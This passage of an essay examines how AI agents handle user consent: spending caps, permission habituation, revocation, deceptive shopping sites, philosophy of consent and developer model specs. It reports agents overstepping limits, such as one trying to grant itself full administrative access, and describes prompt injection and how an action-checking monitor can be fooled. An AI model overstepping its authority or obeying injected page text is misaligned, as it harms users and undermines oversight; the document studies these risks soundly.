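Checking the records took less than half a millisecond in Kadaboina's tests, not counting network traffic or the time the model took to read the terms. The more serious problem is that the service has to trust the agent's account of its understanding. An agent that called its profiling "statistical analysis" might well pass the check. Kadaboina assumes that agents act in good faith, but argues that a false record would at least make a violation easier to prove.

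Even an accurate record doesn't show that Leila agreed. If she never authorised her agent to accept an arbitration clause, the record shows only that the agent accepted one without her permission. Being able to dispute the clause could help her more, as long as the travel site is willing to sell her the holiday without it.

### A spending cap, an expiry date and a sub-agent

Suppose that on Monday Leila signs a token that lets her agent spend up to $1,500 in total on travel to Athens and expires at midnight on Friday. The agent buys refundable flights for $800 and asks a sub-agent to book the hotel. It gives the sub-agent a narrower permission, which covers only hotels in Athens, up to $700, and expires at the same time.

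On Wednesday the sub-agent finds a room for $680. The hotel's website traces the permission back through the main agent to Leila, checks the price and the date, and accepts the booking. It would reject a room for $720 or any booking made on Saturday.

The cap only works if someone keeps a running total. If the main agent copied its $1,500 limit into the sub-agent's permission, the two agents could spend $3,000 between them even though every purchase passed its check, because the airline can't see what the hotel has charged. South and colleagues suggest that booking services store the user's card and enforce the limit. This works for a single service, but for a trip bought from several, Leila's bank or digital wallet would have to subtract each purchase from a shared balance.

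The hotel's checks show who sent the sub-agent and how much it may spend, but not whether Leila agreed to the hotel's terms, which let it share her details with its partners.

### How errors grow along a chain

A task may pass through more hands than this. Leila instructs her agent, which instructs the sub-agent, which contacts a booking platform's agent, which contacts the hotel's agent. That makes four handovers. If each one preserves her intention 95% of the time, and errors occur independently, the share of tasks that arrive intact is

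0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.81

If each of four handovers passes on 95% of tasks intact, about 19 tasks in 100 arrive changed, even though each handover looks reliable by itself. The 95% is an assumption chosen for illustration. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, which is close to the worst case, because four handovers that each go wrong in 5% of tasks can change at most 20% of them. In the best case, the same few ambiguous requests cause all the errors, and 95% of tasks arrive intact.

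For the user's intention to be preserved across four independent handovers in 95% of tasks, each handover would have to preserve it about 98.7% of the time. A check that corrected half of the errors at each handover would raise the overall figure from 81% to about 90%.

These errors are difficult to catch later because the receiving agent may be unable to distinguish the user's instructions from others. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this problem in Claude Code, the company's programming agent. When the main agent gives a sub-agent a task, the instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so anything the main agent has added looks fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has a separate model check the task before the handover and review the sub-agent's actions afterwards, and both checks require extra computation.

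South and colleagues suggest that the receiving agent state in a fixed format how it has interpreted its permissions, for example "read-only access to these two columns". The sending agent or the user can then correct any errors, although delegating saves users less time if they have to confirm every handover.

If Leila asks for a refundable room but the hotel's agent receives a request for any room, a non-refundable booking is outside what she authorised. The hotel may still be able to hold her to the booking if it had no way of knowing she had asked for a refundable room.

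### Grants broader than the task

An agent can also do something the user never wanted without breaking any technical limit. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview study with software practitioners, several participants described agents that did more than asked while staying inside the workspace they had been given.

People often grant very broad permissions to save time. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting the agent run certain commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same in practice. Agents can also grant overly broad permissions. When someone at Anthropic asked for read-only access to billing data, Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control,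 but an automatic check stopped it.

A broad grant can still be valid consent. A developer who knowingly lets an agent run any program can't object merely because it ran one. But an agent's actual authority depends on what its principal can reasonably be taken to want, and someone who gives an agent access to a folder for one repair hasn't asked it to rewrite the whole folder. The user's consent may therefore be much narrower than the technical permission, which sets only its outer limit.

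The remedy is to tailor permissions to the task, but this requires a longer list of rules, which users may have to rewrite for each system the agent works with. Another option is to make the agent stop before an important step. In *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), a second, cheaper model reads only the shopper's stated concern and the product information. If these don't justify a purchase, the shopping agent can do no more than ask for confirmation. This interrupts the user more often, and people get used to interruptions.

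### Approval by habit

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, having earlier reported 93%. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless.

In a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for what it described as a coding study. At one point in each session, a permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

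The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so people may be more careful on their own computers. Anthropic also sells the automatic alternative it compared them with. But the decline fits the findings of *Let the Agent Do It?*, in which participants described people clicking through familiar prompts and skipping reviews under time pressure.

A rough calculation shows that such approvals are weak evidence that a command is safe. Suppose that one command in 100 is dangerous, and that users approve 97% of safe commands and, like the testers, 86.4% of dangerous ones. Then about 0.9% of approved commands are dangerous, compared with 1% of all commands.

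People who review finished code may grow less strict too. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that approval rates for code by GitHub's Copilot rose by 9.1 percentage points as reviewers gained experience, and by 3.8 points for another agent, Devin. Among people who reviewed several agents' work, approval rates rose by similar amounts for Copilot, Devin and OpenAI's Codex. This suggests that the reviewers became less strict, not that the code got better, unless all three agents improved at the same pace.

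Many approval prompts are also hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. Users had switched on automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt contained too little information in 31, with some reports involving both problems. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

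Whether such a click is valid consent depends on why the user didn't know what he was permitting. If he could have read a clear prompt but didn't bother, his consent may well be valid, like that of Dawn, who gave up on the consent form after two minutes. If the prompt gave him no fair chance to understand it, his consent is doubtful. A company that knows its users approve almost everything, and keeps asking in the same way, is like the doctor who learns that patients mistake trials for treatment but doesn't change how he explains the trials.

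There are several ways to make approval mean more:

- Users can approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, so they seem to think about them more, although plans may also contain more to object to. The drawback is that they approve steps whose details they haven't seen.
- The prompt can describe the effect of a command, and the software can make sure that only this effect follows. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) tested this on 97 harmless tasks with simulated approvers. The agents completed all of them, with an average of 0.75 prompts per task. When AI models acted as approvers in another test, they wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, or about 2% once the researchers set aside a flaw in the test material. Users also remain unprotected against any effect the prompt doesn't mention.
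- A second model can do the checking. Anthropic's "auto mode" blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that it had shown to the testers.

Auto mode has been the default for new sessions on several Claude Code plans since August 2026. In an earlier Anthropic test, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and allowed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the checking model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the model treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

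Someone who chooses auto mode consents to a way of selecting actions rather than to each action, like a patient who tells her doctor to do whatever he thinks best. Users who never noticed the new default haven't made even that choice. But fewer approvals need not mean less oversight. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more.

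### Permissions that outlast their purpose

A developer who clicks "don't ask again" to finish one job may leave the permission in place for years. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users had chosen this option for commands or had used a mode that skips permission checks. The share with standing rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. These figures show that many people create permissions with no planned end, though not how many of those permissions are out of date.

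A permission's meaning can also change while its wording stays the same. A rule that lets an agent run scripts in a folder also covers scripts that someone adds next month. The agent may change too. Kadaboina points out that the model that read a service's terms may no longer be the one that acts on them. Anumati therefore requires new consent when the terms, the agent's configuration or the person behind it changes.

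A broker's authority to sell Greenacre at the price of farmland ends when he hears about the oil. An access token doesn't expire when such news arrives, so it can stay technically valid after the user's consent has lapsed. An agent that relies on it then acts without her consent.

An expiry date limits the problem, and it works best when the task has a natural end, like Leila's booking. On other tasks, an agent working overnight may have to stop halfway through when its permission expires, so Kadaboina suggests a grace period for tasks already under way. Shorter permissions also mean more requests for renewal, which users may soon approve without reading.

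### Revocation that doesn't reach everyone

Suppose Leila cancels the trip on Wednesday morning. She tells her main agent, but the sub-agent has its own credential and may still book the hotel. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 30 experts discussed such risks. Jenkins and colleagues warn that downstream agents may keep acting on consent the user has withdrawn. Their warning is based on expert judgement, and they don't estimate how often this happens.

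One remedy is for the hotel to check the revocation address in Leila's token before accepting a booking. This adds a step to every purchase and can reveal to the identity provider where her agents are shopping. If the address doesn't respond, the hotel must either accept the booking and risk missing a revocation, or refuse it and risk blocking a legitimate purchase because of a technical fault.

Another remedy is to make the sub-agent's credential expire quickly. If the sub-agent has to get a new one from the main agent every ten minutes, Leila's cancellation takes effect within ten minutes, even if nobody contacts the hotel. But the main agent then has to stay online for the whole task.

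Neither method can take back information once an agent has shared it. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another, while the first restaurant still has the address. The agent could have waited for a confirmed table before sharing the address, but some services ask for such details first.

Once Leila has revoked her permission, any new booking is made without her consent. The hotel may still be entitled to its money if it had no notice of the revocation, for the same reason that a buyer may be able to enforce a sale after the landowner's call from Lisbon.

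### Websites that deceive agents

An agent with a narrow, up-to-date permission can still click the wrong thing. Several research teams have tested how agents respond to deceptive design.

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) contains 600 tasks on artificial websites and 100 from real ones. *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) uses 313 tasks on 55 real shopping and service websites, with deceptive features added. Both teams also tested people, who didn't know the study was about deceptive design.

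| Test | Tricks that worked on agents | Tricks that worked on people |
|---|---|---|
| Cuvin and colleagues, artificial websites | 60–79% | 31% |
| Cuvin and colleagues, real websites | 55–71% | 33% |
| Guo and colleagues | 32–38% | 33% |

People did about equally well in both studies, but agents did much worse in *DECEPTICON*. Fake signs of popularity account for some of the gap. They worked on agents in 60–94% of attempts on *DECEPTICON*'s artificial websites, but in less than 10% of *SusBench* attempts. One likely reason is that *DECEPTICON* included vague requests, such as buying "the best" air fryer, where popularity can look like evidence of quality, while *SusBench* used more specific instructions. Specific instructions don't help much with hidden information, though, which both agents and people missed more than 80% of the time in *SusBench*.

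Agents and people seem to fall for similar tricks for different reasons. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) found that people relied on habit, while agents concentrated on completing the task. Reasoning doesn't always help agents avoid these tricks. One website in *DECEPTICON* asked whether the user opposed not allowing it to share personal information. The agent recognised the double negative and tried to refuse, but it answered "yes", which allowed the sharing.

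A test that measures only task completion can count some of these failures as successes. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (Shi, Fang and Chen, 2026) tested five models on websites that added unrequested items to the cart or raised the total to 120% of the correct price. GPT-5.1 consistently failed to notice the higher total, even when explicitly instructed to check it, and any overpriced order it completed would have passed such a test.

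*CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, placed agents in nine simulated marketplaces where each task had one best product. Agents bought that product 78.6% of the time on neutral websites, but only 17.3% when the same websites used tactics such as sponsored placement and fees revealed late.

Newer models are harder to steer. In the general store with all the tactics in use, GPT-5 never bought the best product, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90% with more. Cuvin and colleagues had found that larger models were easier to steer, but their smallest model completed only about 12% of its tasks, so it may often have failed before the manipulation could make a difference. Even GPT-5.6 Sol never found the best product in a steered store with 88 pages of results. Few people would read that many pages, but Li and colleagues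 didn't test people for comparison.

A purchase can be poor and still be authorised. If Leila asked for any hotel under $700 and her agent picked a sponsored one for $680, she authorised the booking, even though she could have had a better deal. If she asked for the cheapest hotel, the agent disobeyed her by booking that one. And if the website hid a donation in the cart, she didn't consent to the donation. The website can't rely on the agent's click, just as the buyer with the forged soil report couldn't rely on the broker's signature.

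Warnings help only a little. In *DECEPTICON*, describing deceptive designs to the agents in advance made the tricks about 12% less effective on average, and having a second model point them out made them 28.6% less effective. Li and colleagues did better by making the agent write down the user's aims before browsing and verify its choice before buying. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success in the 88-page store from 0% to 80%, though the search took longer. The method also needs a capable model, since a smaller one succeeded only 4.2% of the time on an easier set of tasks. Human supervision helped in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, but it tired the supervisors, who focused so much on the agent's path that they became less aware of the tricks around it.

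### Hostile text

A web page can also contain instructions aimed at the agent, a technique called prompt injection. A language model receives both its user's request and the page's contents as text, so it may mistake a sentence on the page for an instruction it should follow. Deceptive design usually pushes an agent towards a different purchase, but an injected instruction can make it do something unrelated, such as sending the user's private files to a stranger.

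Anthropic commissioned the testing company Trajectory Labs to try 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attempts succeeded when an automatic reviewer checked the model's actions, and 19.03% succeeded when the model had full access. The test used software from July 2026, and OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.

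Claude Code scans what the agent reads for suspicious instructions. The model that checks the agent's actions receives only the user's messages and the proposed actions, so text on a web page can't influence it directly. But this also means the model can't verify whether the agent found a detail, such as the number of a job to cancel, or made it up.

Narrow permissions limit the damage if these defences fail. An attacker who takes over Leila's hotel agent can spend up to $700 but can't empty her bank account. However, the attacker's purchases within that limit would pass every check described above. The tokens are genuine, the price is under the cap and the date is before Friday, so the log shows an authorised booking. To find out that Leila never consented to it, someone would have to compare the booking with what she asked for.

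## Consent judgments an AI agent has to make for itself

Even without an attacker, it can be hard to tell whether an agent did what its user asked. Nadia runs a small architecture firm. On Monday she tells her AI agent to record Thursday's project video call and send the notes to everyone on the project. She is thinking of her five colleagues. But on Thursday an engineer from a supplier phones in, and a colleague, Marta, mentions that she will be away in May for surgery. An hour after the meeting, the client adds an architect from a rival firm to the project's mailing list, and it is unclear whether he counts as "on the project".

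### Why no list of permissions covers every case

Nadia could add a rule that notes go only to people inside the firm. She would then have to decide whether a freelancer who works there two days a week counts as inside it, and later another case would come up that the rule didn't settle.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language open texture in his paper *Verifiability* (1945). It differs from ordinary vagueness, which we already know about and can fix, for example by choosing how many grains make a "heap". Open texture remains after such repairs, because a case may turn up that nobody had in mind. One of Waismann's examples is an animal that looks like a cat but grows to a gigantic size. We can't tell from our definition of "cat" whether it is one, because we never needed the definition to cover such an animal.

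H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule against vehicles in a park plainly excludes cars, but may or may not exclude a child's electric toy car. Hart says lawmakers leave such gaps because they can't foresee every combination of facts, and so haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. Until a case like the toy car comes up, they haven't considered how much quiet they would give up for the child's fun.

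Hart's second reason matters most for consent. A judge who meets an unclear case has the authority to decide it. Nadia's agent has no such authority over her notes. However well it understands her intentions, it can't discover a decision about the rival architect that she never made. She has to decide now, unless she has already given the agent the power to decide for her.

Developers nevertheless want agents to fill some gaps. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains the company's published rules for its models, expects agents to supply missing details while carefully controlling side effects. *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy* (Singh, 2022) argues that inflexible constraints can't be effective in complex settings, so agents have to regulate one another's conduct as they go.

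### Seven questions

Before an AI agent acts, it needs to know whether the act affects anyone's rights and, if so, whose. If that person has already agreed to something, the agent has to judge what the agreement covers, whether it is valid and whether it is still in force. When someone asks for the user's consent, the agent needs to know whether it may answer for her. If it can't reach the person who can give consent, it has to decide what to do, which may be to wait.

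| Question | At Nadia's meeting | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Is consent needed? | A calendar entry affects only Nadia. A recording affects everyone on the call. | Mostly a rule |
| Whose? | Everyone's for the recording, and Marta's for the news about her surgery. | A rule for voices, judgment for what people reveal |
| Does an earlier yes cover this act? | In January the team agreed to recordings "for the minutes". Nobody mentioned outsiders. | Asking, once the agent has noticed the doubt |
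| Was that yes valid? | The engineer phoned in and never saw the notice about recording. | Judgment, with a rule that everyone must hear the notice |
| Has it lapsed? | Marta says "this is just between us" before she mentions her surgery. | A rule for plain withdrawals, judgment for hints |
| May the agent say yes for Nadia? | The supplier's software asks to keep a copy of the call. | A rule if Nadia has made one, otherwise asking |
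| What if the agent can't ask anyone? | Nadia is on a plane, and the client wants the notes by five o'clock. | Judgment, with a rule that favours waiting |

Rules work well for the recording itself. The agent can ask everyone at the start, which takes a few seconds, and record nothing until they have all agreed. Rules are less reliable for protecting what people reveal. For example, a rule against sharing health information would protect Marta's news, but not a remark that she is looking for another job.

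The January agreement plausibly covers sending the minutes to a colleague who missed the meeting, since minutes are meant to inform people who weren't there, but it doesn't plausibly cover sending them to someone at a rival firm. The agent can ask Nadia whether she wants to share the firm's plans with him, but only if it notices that he differs from the other people on the list.

The agent can't settle every question about validity by asking Nadia. Suppose a trainee clicked "agree" because Nadia, her boss, had announced that the firm records its meetings. Any pressure came from Nadia, so her assurance that the trainee doesn't mind is poor evidence. The agent can't measure the pressure either, but it can reduce it by letting people object privately and by taking written notes instead of recording if anyone objects.

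The agent should treat Marta's "just between us" as a request to stop recording, even though it isn't an explicit one, because a gap in the recording does little harm and she can always say that she doesn't mind. If Nadia has told the agent that suppliers can keep recordings of her, it can agree to the supplier's software doing so on her behalf, but not on behalf of her colleagues.

Doctors rely on hypothetical consent when a patient is unconscious because waiting could kill her, whereas waiting here would only annoy the client. The agent can send the five colleagues a version that leaves out the surgery, and tell the client that the notes will follow once Nadia has landed. If someone at the meeting had said that a balcony in an occupied building might collapse, the danger of waiting would make it easier to justify passing on that one fact, but the justification would not rest on any consent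 from Nadia.

### When to ask

An agent that asked Nadia about every email would save her no time. A simple rule can weigh the interruption against the risk. Let p be the chance that the user approves of an act, h the harm if the agent does it without her approval, and c the cost of interrupting her. If the agent goes ahead, the expected harm is (1 − p)h. If it asks, she loses c, but the unapproved act doesn't happen. So it should ask when

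(1 − p)h > c

Suppose the agent is 98% sure that Nadia wants a room for a follow-up meeting, an interruption costs her 50 cents, and cancelling the room would cost $10. The expected harm of booking without asking is 0.02 × $10 = $0.20, which is less than the cost of interrupting her, so the agent should book the room. If it is equally sure that she wants to send a draft contract, but a mistake would cost $500, the expected harm is $10 and it should ask. At 98% certainty, asking is worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than $25. For a $500 mistake, the agent would have to be at least 99.9% sure to act without asking.

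An agent can use the same arithmetic to decide when to combine questions. A hundred room bookings at 20 cents of expected harm each add up to $20, so the agent should ask once whether it may book rooms in general. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a user asks for a business trip to London and the assistant replies with a single plan to approve, including a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish the bookings.

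An agent can also reduce h. In another of the Spec's examples, a user asks an assistant to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. The assistant offers to show the list of newsletters first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. If a mistake is easy to undo, the agent has less need to ask.

The formula depends on the agent's estimate of p. An agent that has misunderstood its instructions will often be confident, so it will fail to ask when it most needs to. Jenkins and colleagues say that the right threshold for asking is an open question. They suggest that an agent could learn what its user wants and ask only when it is about to depart from the expected path. They also suggest hard-coded stops before certain actions, and proof of identity instead of a simple yes for very sensitive decisions.

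### Tests of overstepping

Some agents misjudge consent. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that agents had treated routine instructions as permission to do more than anyone had asked.

A useful test has to count needless questions as well as unauthorised acts, since an agent that asks about everything never oversteps. Anthropic's test of Claude Code's auto mode, described in the last section, measured both. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents a suite of tests that measures how well models follow OpenAI's rules as a whole.

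To see what auto mode's error rates mean in practice, suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions and that 100 of them go beyond what the user wants. At those rates, the checking model lets 17 of these through and wrongly blocks about 40 of the others. If each question or block costs 50 cents, the total costs are roughly:

| Policy | Each mistake costs $10 | Each mistake costs $500 |
|---|---|---|
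| Never ask | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Always ask, and the user always answers correctly | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Always ask, and the user stops 13.6% of bad actions, like Anthropic's testers | $5,860 | $48,200 |
| Rely on the checker | $230 | $8,560 |

For minor mistakes, selective checking is much better than always asking or never asking. For serious ones, asking every time would be even better if people paid attention, but it is hardly better than never asking when people approve out of habit. The exact totals are unreliable because the one-in-a-hundred rate is an assumption and Anthropic's sample of actions that had gone too far was small. The ranking of the policies is more reliable because the gaps are large in most cases.

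### Where the calculation fails

Suppose the agent becomes 99.95% sure that Nadia would let it send the contract. The expected harm falls to 25 cents, so by the formula the agent should send it. But she still hasn't agreed. The formula treats a prediction of her consent as if it were consent, and even an accurate prediction doesn't give the agent permission.

The October 2026 version of OpenAI's Model Spec includes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). The model may raise this possibility and help the user reflect, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as a decision the user has already made.

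The formula is still useful when Nadia has already authorised her agent to act on its forecasts, for example by telling it to handle routine correspondence as it thinks best. The formula can then help the agent decide when to check with her. Outside that authority, no value of p is high enough to justify acting without asking her.

The formula has a more serious problem when a decision affects other people. Nadia might be happy for the agent to send the client everything, including the news about Marta's surgery. Then p is close to 1, the expected harm is close to zero, and the agent doesn't ask. Adding Marta's distress to h makes almost no difference, because the formula multiplies h by the small chance that Nadia objects. The agent needs a separate p for Marta, but she never authorised it to guess what she would accept.

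### People the user can't speak for

Singh gives the example of an agent that posts a picture of its user, Alice, with her friends. The agent may already have Alice's consent, but it also needs the friends'. Singh thinks the agent has at least an informal duty to look after the friends' interests as well as Alice's.

An agent needs other people's consent when an act would otherwise violate their rights, as posting an embarrassing picture of them might. Singh's further suggestion that, ideally, anyone whom an act might harm should consent to it is too broad. If Nadia's agent helps her win a contract, the losing firm is worse off, but she didn't need its permission to compete. The agent may have other reasons to avoid harming people, but those don't depend on consent.

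AI note-takers, programs that join video calls and transcribe them, routinely raise this problem. In August 2025, Justin Brewer sued Otter.ai, the maker of one such program, in federal court in California. Brewer, who had no account with the company, alleged that its software had recorded one of his calls without his consent and that Otter used such recordings to train its speech recognition.

In most American states, one participant's consent is enough to make a recording lawful. California requires everyone's consent if the conversation is confidential. But even where Nadia's agreement satisfies the law, it doesn't mean the engineer has agreed.

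Some programs announce that anyone who stays on the call consents to the recording. The philosopher John Locke similarly held that people tacitly consent to a government by living under it. Singh describes Hanna Pitkin's objection that this makes consent meaningless, because those who don't consent end up in the same position as those who do. Staying on a call is better evidence of consent than living in a country, since leaving is easier. But it is weak evidence if the person is an employee whose boss called the meeting, and no evidence if they phoned in and never saw the announcement. Even someone who clearly agrees to a recording for the minutes hasn't thereby agreed to its use in training a company's software.

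An AI note-taker can at least ask the people it records for consent, but Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, could not ask the people in the photographs it edited. From late December 2025, users of the social network X had Grok turn photographs of real women into sexualized images that showed them in bikinis or almost naked. Some of the photographs showed children.

The women had often posted the original pictures themselves, which allows other people to look at the pictures but not to digitally undress the person in them. The user's consent is irrelevant. Grok had no way of contacting the woman, and asking the user whether she had agreed would be almost useless, because someone who wants the picture can lie. A chatbot that refuses every such request will occasionally disappoint someone who has permission, but this is a small loss compared with the harm to women who never gave it.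 Neither children nor their parents can give valid consent to such an image of a child.

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, and California's attorney general began another. The European Commission followed with proceedings under the Digital Services Act. X at first limited image generation to paying subscribers, which did not address consent, because the subscriber was usually not the person pictured. A few days later X said it would stop Grok from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

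### Computational models of consent

Some researchers have tried to describe consent precisely enough for software to reason about it. Singh lists nine criteria for valid consent. The consent must be observable and uncoerced. The person giving it must be mentally fit, pay attention, intend to consent, have true and complete beliefs, and meet any legal conditions, such as a minimum age. The person seeking it must not mislead or dominate her.

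Some of these criteria are too strict. Hardly anyone has complete beliefs about what they agree to, and Miguel's consent seemed valid even though he didn't know about the investigator's beard. Domination doesn't always invalidate consent either, if Millum and Garnett are right about patients who join a study because it is their only source of treatment. But Singh also points out that courts usually ask after the event whether someone consented, whereas an agent has to know before it acts.

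Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues (2025), in *Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy*, turn part of this into algorithms. In their model, an agent that wants to use something first finds out who owns it. If the agent owns it or already has consent for that particular act, it can go ahead. Otherwise it has to state its goal and negotiate with the owner. An agreement records

1. who gives consent and who receives it;
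2. the act and the stated goal;
3. the terms, including when the permission starts and expires and usually a commitment to achieve the goal.

The agreement can then be in one of seven states. It starts under negotiation and either fails or becomes active. An active agreement ends when someone honours, violates or withdraws from it, or when it expires unused.

The main example is Facebook's Tag Suggestions, which allegedly stored data about people's faces in violation of an Illinois law. In the model, a user permits Facebook to scan her photo to suggest a tag. Storing her facial data is a different act, so it remains forbidden. This works well for limiting the scope of consent, as long as someone has listed scanning and storing as separate acts in advance.

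Some of the model's results are odder. If Facebook scans the photo and then suggests no tag, it has broken its commitment and so violated the agreement. But if Nadia borrows a colleague's van to collect some chairs and the shop turns out to be closed, she hasn't taken the van without consent. The model also lets an agent state a goal that differs from its real one. The resulting agreement can still count as active, although such a lie would often invalidate the consent.

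The biggest difficulty for Nadia's agent is that the model gives everything exactly one owner. If the notes are in Nadia's account and the model counts them as hers, her agent will conclude that it needs nobody else's permission to share Marta's news. Apeiron (2025), in *Responsible Autonomy for Hybrid Intelligence*, plans to extend the model to shared property, such as a group photo whose subjects have agreed to different things. In another of Apeiron's examples, an agent has a user's permission to send meeting invitations and let other agents forward them. If one of those other agents invites somebody the user doesn't want, it is unclear whether the user has already given up her right to object. Apeiron also plans to compare the model's results with people's intuitions.

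### What developers tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic give their models instructions in ordinary language, which can cover more situations than the algorithms but leave more to interpretation.

OpenAI's 2025 Spec required the user and the assistant to share a clear understanding of what the assistant might do, what side effects were acceptable and when it had to stop for approval. Each agreement needed a time limit, and any sub-agents had to respect the same limits. If exceeding those limits seemed best for the user, the assistant still had to tell the user and ask for wider permission first. This is a good rule for most office work, but it would work badly in the case of the dangerous balcony if Nadia couldn't answer.

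In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care, which includes attention to people the model's work affects. Models should also check with users who might not endorse their own request on reflection, and may not bypass a restriction by delegating the forbidden act.

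The new version makes the control of side effects a default that users can explicitly override, which they couldn't do before. This makes sense when the side effects fall on the user, but less sense when they fall on someone like Marta, because Nadia has no right to waive Marta's protection. Mowshowitz notes that the change may make little practical difference, and that the rules users can't override now put more emphasis on not exposing private information.

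Mowshowitz contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with the emphasis on virtue in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026. The constitution asks the model Claude to behave like a conscientious professional, which includes staying within what it has been asked and authorised to do, and not harming or deceiving third parties for the person it works for. During long tasks, Claude should look for ways to keep working while it waits for an answer, but take special care before destructive actions.

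The constitution also says that if an agent without the authority to approve something tells Claude that a human has approved it, Claude should treat this only as a report of an approval and check it if the stakes are high. This fits the rules on apparent authority, and would help Nadia's agent decide how to respond if the client's agent wrote that "Nadia is fine with sharing the notes".

### Does an agent need a human-like concept of consent?

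OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models must understand human intentions and values to judge situations that their instructions don't address. A sceptic could reply that an agent with strict defaults doesn't need to understand consent. It could stay within a written scope, ask before doing anything with serious consequences, and refuse certain requests outright.

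Strict defaults are useful because people can inspect them and often enforce them from outside the model. A filter that blocks sexualized edits of real people protects them even if the model doesn't understand why such edits are wrong. Text on a hostile website might persuade a model that its user would approve a payment, but her bank's spending cap would still apply. A flexible concept of consent can also become an excuse, because an agent that asks what Nadia would "really" want has more ways to reach the answer that lets it finish the task.

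OpenAI combines the two approaches in "dots", its continuously running agents. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what the agents may do on their own, and a separate check takes place before they act.

Defaults alone are not enough, because they have open texture too. "Ask before doing anything costly" works only if the agent can recognise which actions are costly. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes a case from the new Spec in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to her colleagues about changing a restaurant. She has told ChatGPT in another conversation that she is pregnant, and it should leave this out of the message. A developer could add a rule about pregnancy, but could not write one for everything that people tell one person and not another.

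Even if the agent should ask or refuse whenever a case is unclear, as the sceptic can answer, it first has to recognise that the case is unclear. The rival architect's email address looks like every other address on the list, so an agent that doesn't understand why Nadia cares who reads her notes would send them to him without seeing a reason to ask.

The agent's concept of consent may not have to match ours exactly. People don't fully agree on one themselves, as the dispute over the father who silently waives his claim to the money shows. Examples alone can't settle a concept either. Two agents could agree on every case in their training and still disagree about the next one, just as two people could agree about every ordinary cat and disagree about Waismann's. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers, so they give a model little help with difficult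 cases.

Models may acquire much of the human concept of consent. Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts by default, because so much of its training material is human writing. An agent can sort most office cases correctly without valuing consent for the reasons we do. Those reasons matter more in new cases, because people often extend a concept by asking what it is for.

An agent should probably use its understanding of consent more freely to find limits than to find permissions. If it wrongly decides that the January agreement covers the rival architect, he gets Nadia's plans and she can't get them back, while the opposite mistake only means she has to answer one unnecessary question. The agent can't apply this strictly, because every instruction implies some small permissions. Someone who asks for a follow-up meeting, for example, has presumably agreed to a calendar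 entry. But the agent should infer a permission only when the act is an ordinary part of the task, is easy to undo and affects nobody else's rights.

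## How closely language models' judgments of consent match people's

An AI agent can extend the human concept of consent to new cases only if it has learned roughly the right concept. Researchers can test this by giving people and models the same short story and asking both whether someone in it consented. Ordinary people's answers complicate this test because they differ sharply from the views of most philosophers and many courts on deception.

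### What ordinary people count as consent

Sommers (2020), in *Commonsense Consent*, gave 100 American adults a scenario in which Ellen, who refuses to sleep with married men, agrees to sleep with Frank after he lies to her that he isn't married. Asked how far Ellen had consented, on a scale from 0 to 100, participants gave an average answer of 77, and only 12% chose a number below 50. They also rated the wrongness of Frank's behaviour at 85 out of 100, so they weren't excusing him.

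Averages were similar in other settings, at 67 for a patient whose surgeon lied about whether insurance covered his ankle operation and 73 for a couple who bought a house after the seller lied about termites. All of them would have refused if they had known the truth, so their consent is invalid on the accounts of deception discussed earlier.

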